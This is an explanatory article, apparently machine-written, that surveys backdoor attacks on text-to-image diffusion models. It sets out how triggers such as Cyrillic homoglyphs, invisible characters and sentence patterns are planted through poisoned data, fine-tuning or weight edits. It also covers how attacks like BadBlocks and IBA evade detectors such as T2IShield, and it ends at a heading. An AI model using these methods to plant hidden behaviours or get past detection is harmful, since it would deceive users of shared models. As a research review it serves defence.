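# Backdoor attacks and defences in image generators: from U-Net diffusion models to transformers

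## What is a backdoor in an image generator, and what changed from U-Nets to transformers?

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. The best-known open ones, the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, are chains of neural networks that anyone can download, alter and pass on. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in such a generator. The generator works as usual on ordinary prompts, but when a particular signal (the trigger) appears in the input, it produces something the attacker chose in advance (the backdoor target).

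Security researchers already knew of backdoors in image classifiers, where a small coloured patch in a photograph can make the classifier report one fixed class whatever the photograph shows. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) extended the idea to text-to-image models, and say they were the first to do so through the text encoder. They worked on Stable Diffusion, as did most later researchers. Generators have changed considerably since then, and it is not clear that attacks and defences from that period work on newer models.

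### One letter in a prompt

*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a backdoor with the prompt "A dog on the bench". Clean and backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 both draw a dog on a bench. If someone replaces a Latin "o" in the prompt with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, the backdoored copy draws a bird on the bench instead. The two letters look the same on the screen, but the software treats them as different symbols because they are stored as different Unicode characters, U+006F for the Latin letter and U+043E for the Cyrillic one. The Cyrillic "o" is the trigger and the bird is the target.

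These look-alike letters are called homoglyphs. Struppek and colleagues took their idea from earlier findings that unmodified models react to a single non-Latin character, sometimes with culturally biased images. An odd picture after a Cyrillic letter is therefore little evidence of a backdoor until someone has run the same prompt through a clean copy of the model.

Almost anything can serve as a trigger, including an emoji or a common word. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) advises against rare strings such as "cf", which both people and filters spot easily. In models that take no text, attackers have put the trigger into the random noise from which generation starts. Users will type a common word without the attacker's help, but they will hardly ever type a Cyrillic "o" by accident. The attacker must get that character into their prompts, for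 instance by posting a prompt on a website for people to copy or by offering a tool that "improves" prompts.

Chen and colleagues distinguish targets that replace the whole prompt, one object (dog to bird), the style, or the action between figures. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks on diffusion models, also includes targets where the model returns one fixed image or adds a patch to whatever it draws. The attacker wants the target to appear when the trigger does, and the model to behave like the original otherwise. Most of the measures discussed below check one or the other.

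### What is not a backdoor

A jailbreak also produces pictures that the developer did not want. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a manipulated input that gets past the safety checker and produces unsafe content, and an adversarial input as one that more generally pushes a model into a wrong result. Both exploit a model as the developer left it. If you install a fresh copy of the original weights and run the same prompt again, a jailbreak still works, but a prompt that a backdoor had turned from a dog into a bird produces a dog again.

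Concept editing is harder to distinguish from a backdoor, because it also changes a model's weights so that certain words produce a different picture. Developers use it, for example, to stop a model from generating nudity. The technique can even be identical. Struppek and colleagues use their own backdoor attack to erase phrases linked to nudity or violence from a text encoder. The remaining difference is that the editor acts openly and for the model's users, whereas a backdoor has to stay hidden from them.

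### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker controls only some of the training data. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who places manipulated image-caption pairs in a public dataset, or spreads them across websites that a developer later scrapes. This attacker cannot control how, or whether, the developer trains on them, and wants to keep the injection rate low. The injection rate is the poisoned share of the training set.

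An attacker who publishes a whole model has a much stronger position. Training is expensive, so many people outsource it or start from a public checkpoint (a saved set of weights). The attacker can fine-tune such a checkpoint with any objective and release it as a legitimate model that does well on standard benchmarks.

The attacker can also publish just one component. Struppek and colleagues chose the text encoder because many developers download a pre-trained one and never train it further, so the backdoor does not have to survive later training. Their attacker does not need to know anything about the victim's other components.

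An adapter is another component that is distributed separately. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves a model's weights frozen and adds a small correction to them. The adapted model uses $W + BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which holds a million numbers, a rank-4 correction needs only 8,000. Users share adapters to add a style or a character to a model they already have. Installing one also installs anything else its maker trained into it, including any backdoor.

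The usual labels for these positions mean different things in different papers. Braun and colleagues call the data-only attacker "black-box" and the one with access to training "white-box". In the survey by Wei and colleagues, a black-box attacker sees only the finished images.

It is unknown whether a backdoored image generator has ever circulated outside research. In these attacks, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Struppek and colleagues suggest that an attacker might spread a model through spoofed download addresses or malicious code repositories, but they don't report any cases of this. This lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor doesn't affect clean prompts, so users would have little reason to look for it.

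### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pads the sequence to a fixed length. The text encoder turns each token into a vector that also reflects the words around it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this encoder is CLIP-L, the text half of a model trained to match images with captions.

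The image starts as random noise in a compressed form called a latent, which is a grid much coarser than the final image, with several numbers at each position. The denoiser takes the noisy latent, the current noise level (the timestep) and the text vectors, and estimates the noise in the latent. A sampling procedure removes part of that noise and calls the denoiser again, often dozens of times. An image decoder then expands the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

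More than one of these places could contain a backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' example, it is in the text encoder. The Cyrillic "o" changes the vectors the encoder produces, and the unmodified denoiser draws the bird those vectors describe.

### The U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, which Rombach and colleagues built mainly from convolutions, filters that combine each position with its near neighbours. A contracting path lowers the resolution in steps, so a filter of the same size covers more of the picture at each step. An expanding path then raises the resolution again, and skip connections carry fine detail from the first path to the second.

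Text and timestep enter separately. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lays out, the network adds the timestep inside its convolutional blocks, while the text comes in through cross-attention. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places the cross-attention layers at three resolution levels. Each of them computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y).$$

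Here $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the U-Net's features of the noisy latent $z_t$, $\tau(y)$ for the text vectors of the prompt $y$, $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, and the three $W$ for learned matrices. Every image position forms a query and compares it with a key from every text token. The softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the tokens' values. A map of the weights for the token "dog" over the image shows roughly where the dog will appear. Several defences rely on such maps.

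Information flows only from the text to the image positions, and the text vectors $\tau(y)$ stay the same in every layer and at every step.

In training, the developer adds a known amount of random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real image and penalises the network for its error in guessing that noise:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\,\right].$$

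### PixArt-α keeps cross-attention

A diffusion transformer (DiT) replaces the U-Net with a stack of identical transformer blocks. It cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token and passes the whole sequence through the blocks at a constant resolution. Self-attention lets every patch use information from every other patch, however far apart they are.

The original DiT generated images from class labels, not prompts. According to *Lay2Story* (2025), each block of PixArt-α, an early text-to-image diffusion transformer, applies self-attention to the image tokens and then cross-attention to the text, which is encoded by T5, a model trained only on text. PixArt-α is therefore an intermediate case that replaces the U-Net with a transformer but keeps the older one-way flow of information from fixed text vectors to the image.

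### Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX mix text and image

Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* that feeding a fixed text representation into the model is not ideal. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3 instead uses their multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, which has separate weights for text tokens and image tokens. The model combines the two through joint attention, in which it joins both sequences and lets every token attend to every other one.

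For a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3 shrinks each side by a factor of 8, and patches of two by two halve it again, which leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) lists 333 text positions for the closely related Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 77 from CLIP and 256 from T5. Together they give an attention table of 4,429 rows and 4,429 columns, with four regions. The U-Net already had image attending to image, as self-attention, and image attending to text, as cross-attention. Text attending to text used to happen only inside the text encoder. Text attending to image is new to the denoiser, so the vector for "dog" now changes as the picture takes shape.

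The softmax also spans both text and image tokens, so an image position now splits its attention between words and other parts of the picture. The U-Net used a separate softmax for the words.

Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and T5-XXL with 4.7 billion parameters. Esser and colleagues keep all three frozen. The model receives token vectors and a pooled vector that coarsely summarises the whole prompt. It combines the pooled vector with the timestep and uses the result to rescale the activations inside every block, which is called modulation. Part of the text therefore enters through a channel that carried only the timestep in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

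FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, is a related model with 12 billion parameters. It has 19 double-stream blocks similar to those of Stable Diffusion 3, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens share one set of weights. The T5-XXL text encoder supplies up to 512 token vectors, and the CLIP-L text encoder supplies the pooled vector. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that the token vectors carry the detailed meaning of the prompt and the pooled vector provides global conditioning.

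Esser and colleagues compared the designs by training each on the same 12 million captioned images. A plain DiT, which puts text and image tokens in one sequence and uses the same weights for both, did worse than a hybrid of U-Net and transformer. A DiT with cross-attention did better than the hybrid, and MM-DiT did best. They measured image quality and agreement with the prompt, not security.

### Rectified flow

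Both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also have a different training objective, rectified flow. It connects a clean latent $x_0$ and a noise sample $\epsilon$ with a straight line,

$$z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x_0$. Suppose one number in the clean latent is 2 and the noise at that spot is −1. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.5, and the velocity is −3 at every point of the line. A perfect prediction at the noisy end would recover the clean value in one step: −1 − (−3) = 2. A real network cannot know which of many possible pictures a given noise sample will become, so its paths bend and it takes more steps. *DifFRACT* lists 40 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 50 for the standard open version of FLUX.1 and 4 for the fast one.

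The flow objective is closer to the older noise-prediction objective than its new name suggests. Esser and colleagues show that one can rewrite the flow loss as a noise-prediction loss with different weights for different noise levels. In their ranking of 61 training formulations, plain rectified flow ranked below the noise-prediction recipe from latent diffusion. Only versions of rectified flow that concentrated training on the middle of the path ranked above that recipe.

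### Generators that predict tokens

An autoregressive image generator has no denoiser at all. A separate network first learns to express any image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as text consists of words. A transformer then produces the image one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on everything before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

OpenAI's first DALL·E and Google's Parti worked this way, but long token sequences needed a lot of computation, and diffusion became the main method. According to Braun and colleagues, LlamaGen, which scaled up a language-model architecture for images, showed that the approach can compete with diffusion again. A variant called VAR first predicts a coarse version of the whole picture, then finer ones.

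Unified models such as Janus, Emu3 and Liquid go further and handle text and images in a single transformer. In Liquid, prompt words and image pieces share one vocabulary, and the prompt is the beginning of the sequence. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) says text-to-image generation has recently shifted to multimodal language models as its paradigm. That may be premature, given how many diffusion models remain in use.

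| Generator | Denoiser | Text encoders | Route of text into the image | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | CLIP-L | Cross-attention at several resolutions | Noise prediction |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion transformer | T5 | Cross-attention in the transformer blocks | Denoising diffusion |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | MM-DiT | CLIP-L, CLIP-G, T5-XXL | Joint attention, plus a pooled vector that modulates the blocks | Rectified flow |
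| FLUX.1 | Transformer with double-stream and single-stream blocks | T5-XXL, CLIP-L | Joint attention over T5 tokens, plus a pooled vector that modulates the blocks | Rectified flow |
| Liquid | None | None separate | Prompt tokens precede image tokens in one sequence | Next-token prediction |

These changes were introduced separately. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, had two text encoders but still used a U-Net as its denoiser, while PixArt-α had a transformer with a single text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 differ in denoiser, encoders and objective, so comparing them does not show which of these changes mattered.

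### How researchers measure backdoors and defences

Suppose a tester gives the backdoored model 100 prompts about dogs, each with a Cyrillic "o", and gets a bird 90 times. The attack success rate (ASR) is 90%. The tester then runs 100 prompts with ordinary letters and gets two unrequested birds. The false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs that still produce the target, is 2%.

ASR depends on which person or model judges whether a picture shows a bird. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, where the backdoor turned dogs into cats on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attack called EvilEdit had an ASR of 37.1% with an image classifier as judge and 61.1% with the language model GPT-4o. ASR also doesn't measure whether the rest of the picture matches the prompt, such as whether the bench is still there in the running example. The whole-prompt attack of Struppek and colleagues reached 96.8% under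 GPT-4o in the same test, but preserved only 5.5% of the prompt's other content.

Two further measures concern image quality and agreement with the prompt. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It extracts features from both sets with a pretrained network, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the summaries. A lower FID is better. On clean prompts, four of the five dog-to-cat attacks that Lin and colleagues tested had an FID between 17.7 and 19.3. The fifth had an FID of 38.3, which suggests that it had damaged the model in general. FIDs from different papers may not be on the same scale. Esser and colleagues, for example, compute theirs on CLIP features.

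The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text. A triggered picture should score high against "A bird on the bench" if the attack worked, while a clean picture should score high against the user's original prompt.

Detectors need separate measures. Suppose a detector gives three triggered prompts suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean prompts scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.45, it misses one triggered prompt and wrongly flags one clean prompt, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises the same detector's accuracy to 83%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt in which the triggered prompt has the higher score, with ties counting half. Here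 eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 89%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Even when the AUROC is high, the user still has to find a threshold that works, and if almost every prompt is clean, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

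## How do backdoor attacks on U-Net models work?

A text-to-image model starts from random noise and a prompt, and an attacker can hide a trigger in either. The attacker can change the weights of the whole denoiser, a few of its layers, or the text encoder in front of it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers studied most of these combinations on Stable Diffusion 1.x and smaller U-Net models. In 2025 and 2026, they mostly reused the same mechanisms and tried to reduce the resources they need or make them harder to detect.

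### Triggers in the noise

The earliest attacks on the diffusion process itself, BadDiffusion (2022) and TrojDiff (2023), target models that turn noise into a picture without a text prompt. The trigger is a pattern laid over the starting noise, such as a grey box or a stop sign in BadDiffusion and a whole picture of Hello Kitty in TrojDiff. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) later introduced a general scheme that includes BadDiffusion as a special case.

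In ordinary training, the mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ is

$$x_t=\hat\alpha(t)\,x_0+\hat\beta(t)\,\epsilon,$$

with weights that depend on the timestep $t$. The attacker trains on a second mixture alongside it:

$$x'_t=\hat\alpha(t)\,y+\hat\rho(t)\,r+\hat\beta(t)\,\epsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the backdoor target, $r$ is an image with the trigger stamped on it, and the weight $\hat\rho$ rises from about zero at the clean end to one at the noisy end. For example, if a pixel is −1 in the target and 0.8 in the stamped image, and the noise draw is 0.5, the mixture at the noisy end is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Halfway, with weights of 0.7 on the target, 0.3 on the stamped image and 0.7 on the noise, the mixture is −0.11, and at the clean end it is −1. The network learns to reverse this path when it starts from marked noise and the ordinary path when it starts from unmarked noise.

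The loss has one term for each path:

$$L=\eta_c\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2+\eta_p\,\Big\lVert\epsilon-\frac{2H(t)}{(1+\zeta)\,G^2(t)}\,r-\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second trains the network to predict the noise together with a share of the stamped image, so each denoising step also removes some of the mark. $H$ and $G$ follow from the noise schedule, and $\eta_c$ and $\eta_p$ balance the two goals. The number $\zeta$ is 1 for sampling procedures (samplers) that add fresh randomness at every step and 0 for deterministic ones, so a deterministic sampler needs a correction twice as large.

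That factor of two affects which samplers an attack works with. BadDiffusion had the correction for random samplers built in, and Chou and colleagues found that it fails with deterministic samplers such as DDIM, which are widely used because they need fewer steps. TrojDiff works with DDIM, but the attacker has to modify the sampler as well as the model. VillanDiffusion works with ordinary, unmodified samplers.

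Grey boxes and stop signs are both easy to spot. *UIBDiffusion*, by Han, Zhao and colleagues, replaces them with a faint, unstructured pattern borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. The pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation, a small change that makes a classifier err on most images it is added to. Han and colleagues train a network to produce the perturbation, then use it as the trigger in VillanDiffusion's scheme. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this trigger changes no pixel by more than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for the older triggers.

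UIBDiffusion was tested on three kinds of diffusion model without text input. On the basic kind, DDPM, it reached an ASR of 100% with 5% of the training set poisoned, while VillanDiffusion reached 56%. A failure rate of almost half is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, which gives VillanDiffusion's outputs at 5% poisoning an average structural similarity to the target of 0.99, where 1 means identical. UIBDiffusion's advantage is clearer at 2% poisoning, where its similarity was 0.96 and VillanDiffusion's was 0.01. Clean images kept an FID close to that of the original model, though heavy poisoning made them worse.

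To use any of these triggers, an attacker must control the starting noise. Most text-to-image software generates this noise itself, at random, so an ordinary user would never supply the trigger by accident and an outsider would have trouble inserting it. Triggers in the prompt are a more realistic threat to such software.

### Fine-tuning the denoiser

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) put the trigger in the prompt and the backdoor in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their main trigger is a zero-width space, an invisible character that the text encoder still processes. Their attacker controls the whole training process, including the loss, which is more than the data poisoning named in the title.

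The attack, BadT2I, has three kinds of target. The pixel version puts a fixed patch in the upper left corner of every triggered picture, the object version turns one thing into another, and the style version makes the picture look like, for example, a watercolour. For the object version, which turns dogs into cats, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{cat}},t,c_{\text{dog+trigger}})-\hat\epsilon(z_{\text{cat}},t,c_{\text{cat}})\rVert^2\\&+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_{\text{dog}},t,c_{\text{dog}})-\hat\epsilon(z_{\text{dog}},t,c_{\text{dog}})\rVert^2.\end{aligned}$$

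The symbol $\hat\epsilon$ stands for a frozen copy of the clean U-Net, which serves as a teacher. The first term plants the backdoor. The teacher gets a noisy cat picture and its true caption, while the U-Net in training gets the same noisy picture with a caption that says "dog" and contains the hidden character. The U-Net is trained to match the teacher's output despite the different caption. The second term preserves clean behaviour by training the U-Net to match the teacher when both get a dog picture with an ordinary dog caption. The style version works in the same way, with words like "watercolor painting" added to the teacher's caption. The pixel version needs no teacher for the backdoor term, since the attacker can paste the patch into real images and train on them.

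Patches were the easiest backdoors to plant. The three that Zhai and colleagues tried had an attack success rate (ASR) between 88.5% and 98.8%. The ASR was 65.8% for turning dogs into cats, 73.0% for turning motorbikes into bicycles, and between 60.1% and 75.7% for the three styles. The clean model's FID was 12.97, and the backdoored models stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, so the backdoors barely affected the quality of clean images. In the pixel version, training without the preserving term gave a worse FID and a less accurate patch.

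The object backdoor responds to meaning as well as to the exact word. A triggered prompt about a puppy produced a kitten, although Zhai and colleagues had not trained on the word "puppy". The attention maps are consistent with this, as the hidden character's map covered the patch in the pixel version, the nose, whiskers and ears in the cat version, and the whole image in the style version.

They also tried the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger. At first, the patch appeared even when a prompt contained only some of those words, which would soon have exposed the backdoor. They fixed this by adding partial phrases to the clean-behaviour examples.

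VillanDiffusion also has a prompt-triggered version. It pairs captions containing the trigger with the target image, then trains the model on these pairs alongside normal ones, using the ordinary noise loss. Chou and colleagues present it as the first demonstration that a prompt can trigger a backdoor in a model whose text encoder is unmodified.

### Fine-tuning the text encoder

*Rickrolling the Artist*, by Struppek and colleagues, does the opposite and leaves the U-Net alone. It also uses a frozen teacher, in this case the clean text encoder $E$, and trains a copy $\tilde E$ with two cosine similarities:

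$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\cos(\tilde E(w),E(w))\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[\cos(\tilde E(v\oplus t),E(y))\big].$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The first term keeps the copy's output for an ordinary prompt $w$ close to the clean encoder's. For a prompt $v$ with the trigger character $t$ (a Cyrillic "o", for example) inserted, the second term moves the copy's output towards the clean encoder's output for a target prompt $y$, such as "A bird on the bench". Both terms use only the encoders' outputs for text prompts, so the training needs no images.

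Zhai and colleagues reasonably object that this kind of attack gives little control over the picture, because it leaves the diffusion process unchanged. The attacker can only produce images that the clean U-Net would generate for some prompt, so they cannot place an exact patch in a corner. Anyone who suspects the backdoor can also remove it easily by replacing the text encoder with a fresh copy. This does not work against BadT2I, where the backdoor is in the U-Net, although Han and colleagues say it works against prompt-triggered attacks in general.

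### Editing the cross-attention weights

With EvilEdit (2024), Wang, Guo and colleagues dispensed with training. The U-Net reads the prompt only through the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The attacker looks for a new matrix $W'$ close to the old one that satisfies

$$W'c_{\text{trigger}}\approx W c_{\text{target}},$$

where $c_{\text{trigger}}$ and $c_{\text{target}}$ are the text encoder's vectors for the two phrases. After the edit, the image positions get the target's keys and values whenever the trigger is in the prompt, and the U-Net draws accordingly. Because the matrix acts linearly on the text vectors, this is a least-squares problem with a direct solution. It needs no images and no rounds of training, and the paper's title promises a backdoor "in one second".

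Because of the linear form, an edit that moves the trigger's vector also moves, to some degree, every other vector that partly points the same way, so words with a similar meaning can change too. Concept editing by the same method has the same risk.

### Personalisation with the wrong pictures

Personalisation tools let people teach a model a new subject, such as their own dog, from a handful of photographs and a new word. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024) used these tools to plant backdoors by pairing photographs with words that do not match them. For example, pictures of another object can be labelled "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up token. The model then draws that object when a prompt contains the full phrase, but still draws ordinary dogs when it contains only "dog". The attacker needs only a few images and software that hobbyists already use.

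### The five prompt attacks side by side

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran all five prompt-triggered attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 as baselines for their own attack in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They also used LPIPS, a learned score for how different two pictures look (0 means no difference), to compare the backdoored model's pictures for clean prompts with the original model's.

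| Attack | Part altered | ASR | LPIPS, clean prompts | FID, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | – | 0.00 | 24.49 |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 90.8% | 0.67 | 24.48 |
| BadT2I | Denoiser | 53.6% | 0.23 | 24.43 |
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 97.6% | 0.18 | 24.81 |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 100% | 0.19 | 24.21 |
| Personalisation | Word vector or denoiser, depending on the tool | 74.5% | 0.47 | 24.43 |

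By FID, all five models are as good as the original on clean prompts. But LPIPS shows that pictures from VillanDiffusion and the personalisation attack, though of normal quality, differ from those the original model would have generated. A user would notice this only by comparing them with pictures from a clean copy of the model. These numbers come from researchers promoting a rival attack, and other reruns produced quite different values for EvilEdit and Rickrolling the Artist.

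The attacks also differ in how well they survive further training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, implanted four of the attacks in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the text encoder on clean data for 500 steps. Rickrolling the Artist fell only from 97.3% to 93.8%, and VillanDiffusion from 99.5% to 71.3%. EvilEdit dropped from 75.8% to 12.3% and BadT2I from 65.5% to 12.0%.

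The result for BadT2I seems surprising, because the patch survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning in the original paper's test. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues retrained the text encoder. A backdoor in the U-Net responds to a particular text vector, so if the encoder produces a slightly different vector for the trigger, the backdoor may no longer activate. The same would apply to EvilEdit. The patch was also BadT2I's most reliable target, so the two tests may not have started from equally strong backdoors.

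### BadBlocks changes fewer weights

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, asked whether an attacker needs to train the whole U-Net. They trained only 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters (1.7%), all in selected layers of the upsampling blocks in the expanding path, and froze the rest.

This was enough to make the model return a chosen image. With an invisible character, a phrase or a Greek letter as the trigger, the ASR was 99.95% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.82% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 99.97% on Realistic Vision 4.0, a community model. The FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell slightly on the other two. Wu and colleagues judged success by how closely the output resembled the target image, so these rates are not comparable with those for turning dogs into cats.

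Wu and colleagues say BadBlocks needs 30% of the usual computing resources and 20% of the GPU time. Those figures are accurate relative to BadT2I. For one pass over 20,000 samples, BadBlocks needed 5.6 GB of GPU memory and 1.4 hours, while BadT2I needed 18.5 GB and 7.5 hours. The saving is much smaller relative to Rickrolling the Artist, a text-encoder attack that needed 7.0 GB and 3.2 hours. An ordinary gaming card has enough memory for BadBlocks, and Wu and colleagues say they ran the attack successfully on two consumer graphics cards. They also say VillanDiffusion alters the text encoder, although its inventors describe leaving the text encoder untouched as one of its novelties.

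Altering more blocks did not make the backdoor stronger, and altering too many could weaken it. It is less clear which layers inside a block matter. According to the text of *BadBlocks*, the transformer and normalisation layers together can carry the backdoor, while the convolutional ResNet layers only protect image quality, but according to a figure caption in the same paper, an effective attack needs at least the ResNet and transformer layers. At poisoning rates below 10%, the small trained part could no longer reproduce the target in high resolution.

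BadBlocks is also harder to detect. The detector T2IShield flags prompts whose words all have suspiciously similar attention maps, and it averages the maps over the blocks of the U-Net. If most blocks are clean, the average looks nearly normal. With the Cyrillic "o" as the trigger, one version of T2IShield detected 95.8% of triggered prompts under the standard Rickrolling attack and 10.3% after Wu and colleagues combined the attack with BadBlocks, while the ASR stayed at about 99%.

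### A sentence pattern as the trigger

Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade detectors, but their attack, IBA (also titled *Trigger without Trace*), targets the text encoder. It is designed around two signs that reveal older backdoors. First, a strong trigger overrides the rest of the prompt, so the image stays the same when someone adds or removes other words. Second, the attention maps show the similarity that T2IShield uses to detect backdoors.

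IBA avoids the first by using grammar as its trigger. Zhang and colleagues searched a large collection of real users' prompts for rare sentence patterns and chose one that fits sentences like "His dog in the yard barked at the man". Any sentence with that pattern produces the target, such as the Eiffel Tower at midnight. The training data also include the same sentences with a word added, removed or moved, which teach the encoder to behave normally when the pattern is broken. If a detector changes a few words, it therefore breaks the trigger, and the picture changes as it would for an ordinary prompt.

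To counter the second habit, the attack adds a third loss term to the usual two for backdoor and clean behaviour. Training passes prompts through the U-Net, summarises each prompt's attention maps in a covariance matrix, and penalises the difference between the matrices of triggered and clean prompts. Only the text encoder's weights are updated. Adding this term reduced the share of triggered prompts that T2IShield detected from nearly all to nearly zero, while the attack success rate remained close to 100%.

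On Stable Diffusion 1.4, IBA reached an ASR of 97.5%. The FID on clean prompts rose from 19.08 to 20.82, and three detectors each caught between 0.5% and 3% of triggered prompts. But the attack seems delicate. When half of the training prompts carried the trigger, the FID rose to 59.8. Chen, Jiang and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran IBA on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its ASR was 66.2%, the FID on clean prompts doubled to 48.7, and NaviT2I, a detector that the original tests did not include, caught 83% of triggered prompts.

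### A meaning as the trigger

A grammatical trigger still depends on how the prompt is worded. In 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues introduced SemBD, an attack whose trigger is a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. "A butterfly was chased by the cat in the yard" should activate the backdoor as well as "In the backyard, this cat ran after a butterfly".

Technically it is a relative of EvilEdit. The attacker again changes only the key and value matrices, but fits them to a set of paraphrases $c_i$ where EvilEdit uses a single trigger phrase. For each of the two matrices the loss has the form

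$$\sum_i\lVert W'c_i-Wc_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\lVert W'c_j-Wc_j\rVert^2.$$

The vectors $c_j$ in the second sum belong to fragments of the trigger sentences, such as the cat without the butterfly. The new matrix must give the same result as the old one for these vectors.

Paraphrases that the attacker never trained on also activate the backdoor, because the text encoder places sentences with the same meaning close together. If two text vectors differ by at most $\varepsilon$, their keys differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the norm of the matrix that maps text vectors to keys. Chen, Jiang and colleagues extend this bound to the output of the whole attention layer. The bound explains why neighbouring sentences behave alike, but nobody has measured its constants, so the size of the neighbourhood has to be found by experiment.

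In the experiments, the ASR was 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 across 100 new paraphrases, and 99.8% on average on SDXL. The FID changed little, from 24.49 to 23.83 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 29.79 to 30.35 on SDXL. On clean prompts, the backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an LPIPS of 0.33, which means its images differ more from the original model's than those produced under EvilEdit or Rickrolling the Artist.

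The attack's main weakness is that incomplete scenes can also set off the backdoor. About 80% of them did so without the second sum in the loss. Including it lowered the rate to 3.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5.7% on SDXL, but the rate was much higher for some kinds of prompt. On SDXL, the target appeared for 37.8% of prompts that left out the cat and 30.0% of those that left out the yard. Similar scenes, such as a dog chasing the butterfly, set off the backdoor in 8.0% of cases.

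Unlike a Cyrillic "o", this kind of trigger can appear in a prompt by chance, since a user may well ask for a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. The attacker doesn't have to secretly insert anything into the prompt, but loses control over who sees the target and when, and a puzzled user may report it.

The detectors flagged SemBD's triggered prompts only slightly more often than clean prompts. NaviT2I flagged 12.0% of triggered prompts and 9.8% of prompts given to the clean model. For UFID, a detector that rewrites the prompt and checks whether the picture changes, the figures were 20.1% and 18.7%. Much of SemBD's protection against T2IShield comes from its choice of target. Its targets contain several things, such as an astronaut with a backpack riding a horse on Mars, which spreads the attention over many words. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues used a target with a single object, the two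 versions of T2IShield caught 100% and 98% of triggered prompts.

### No transformers among the test models

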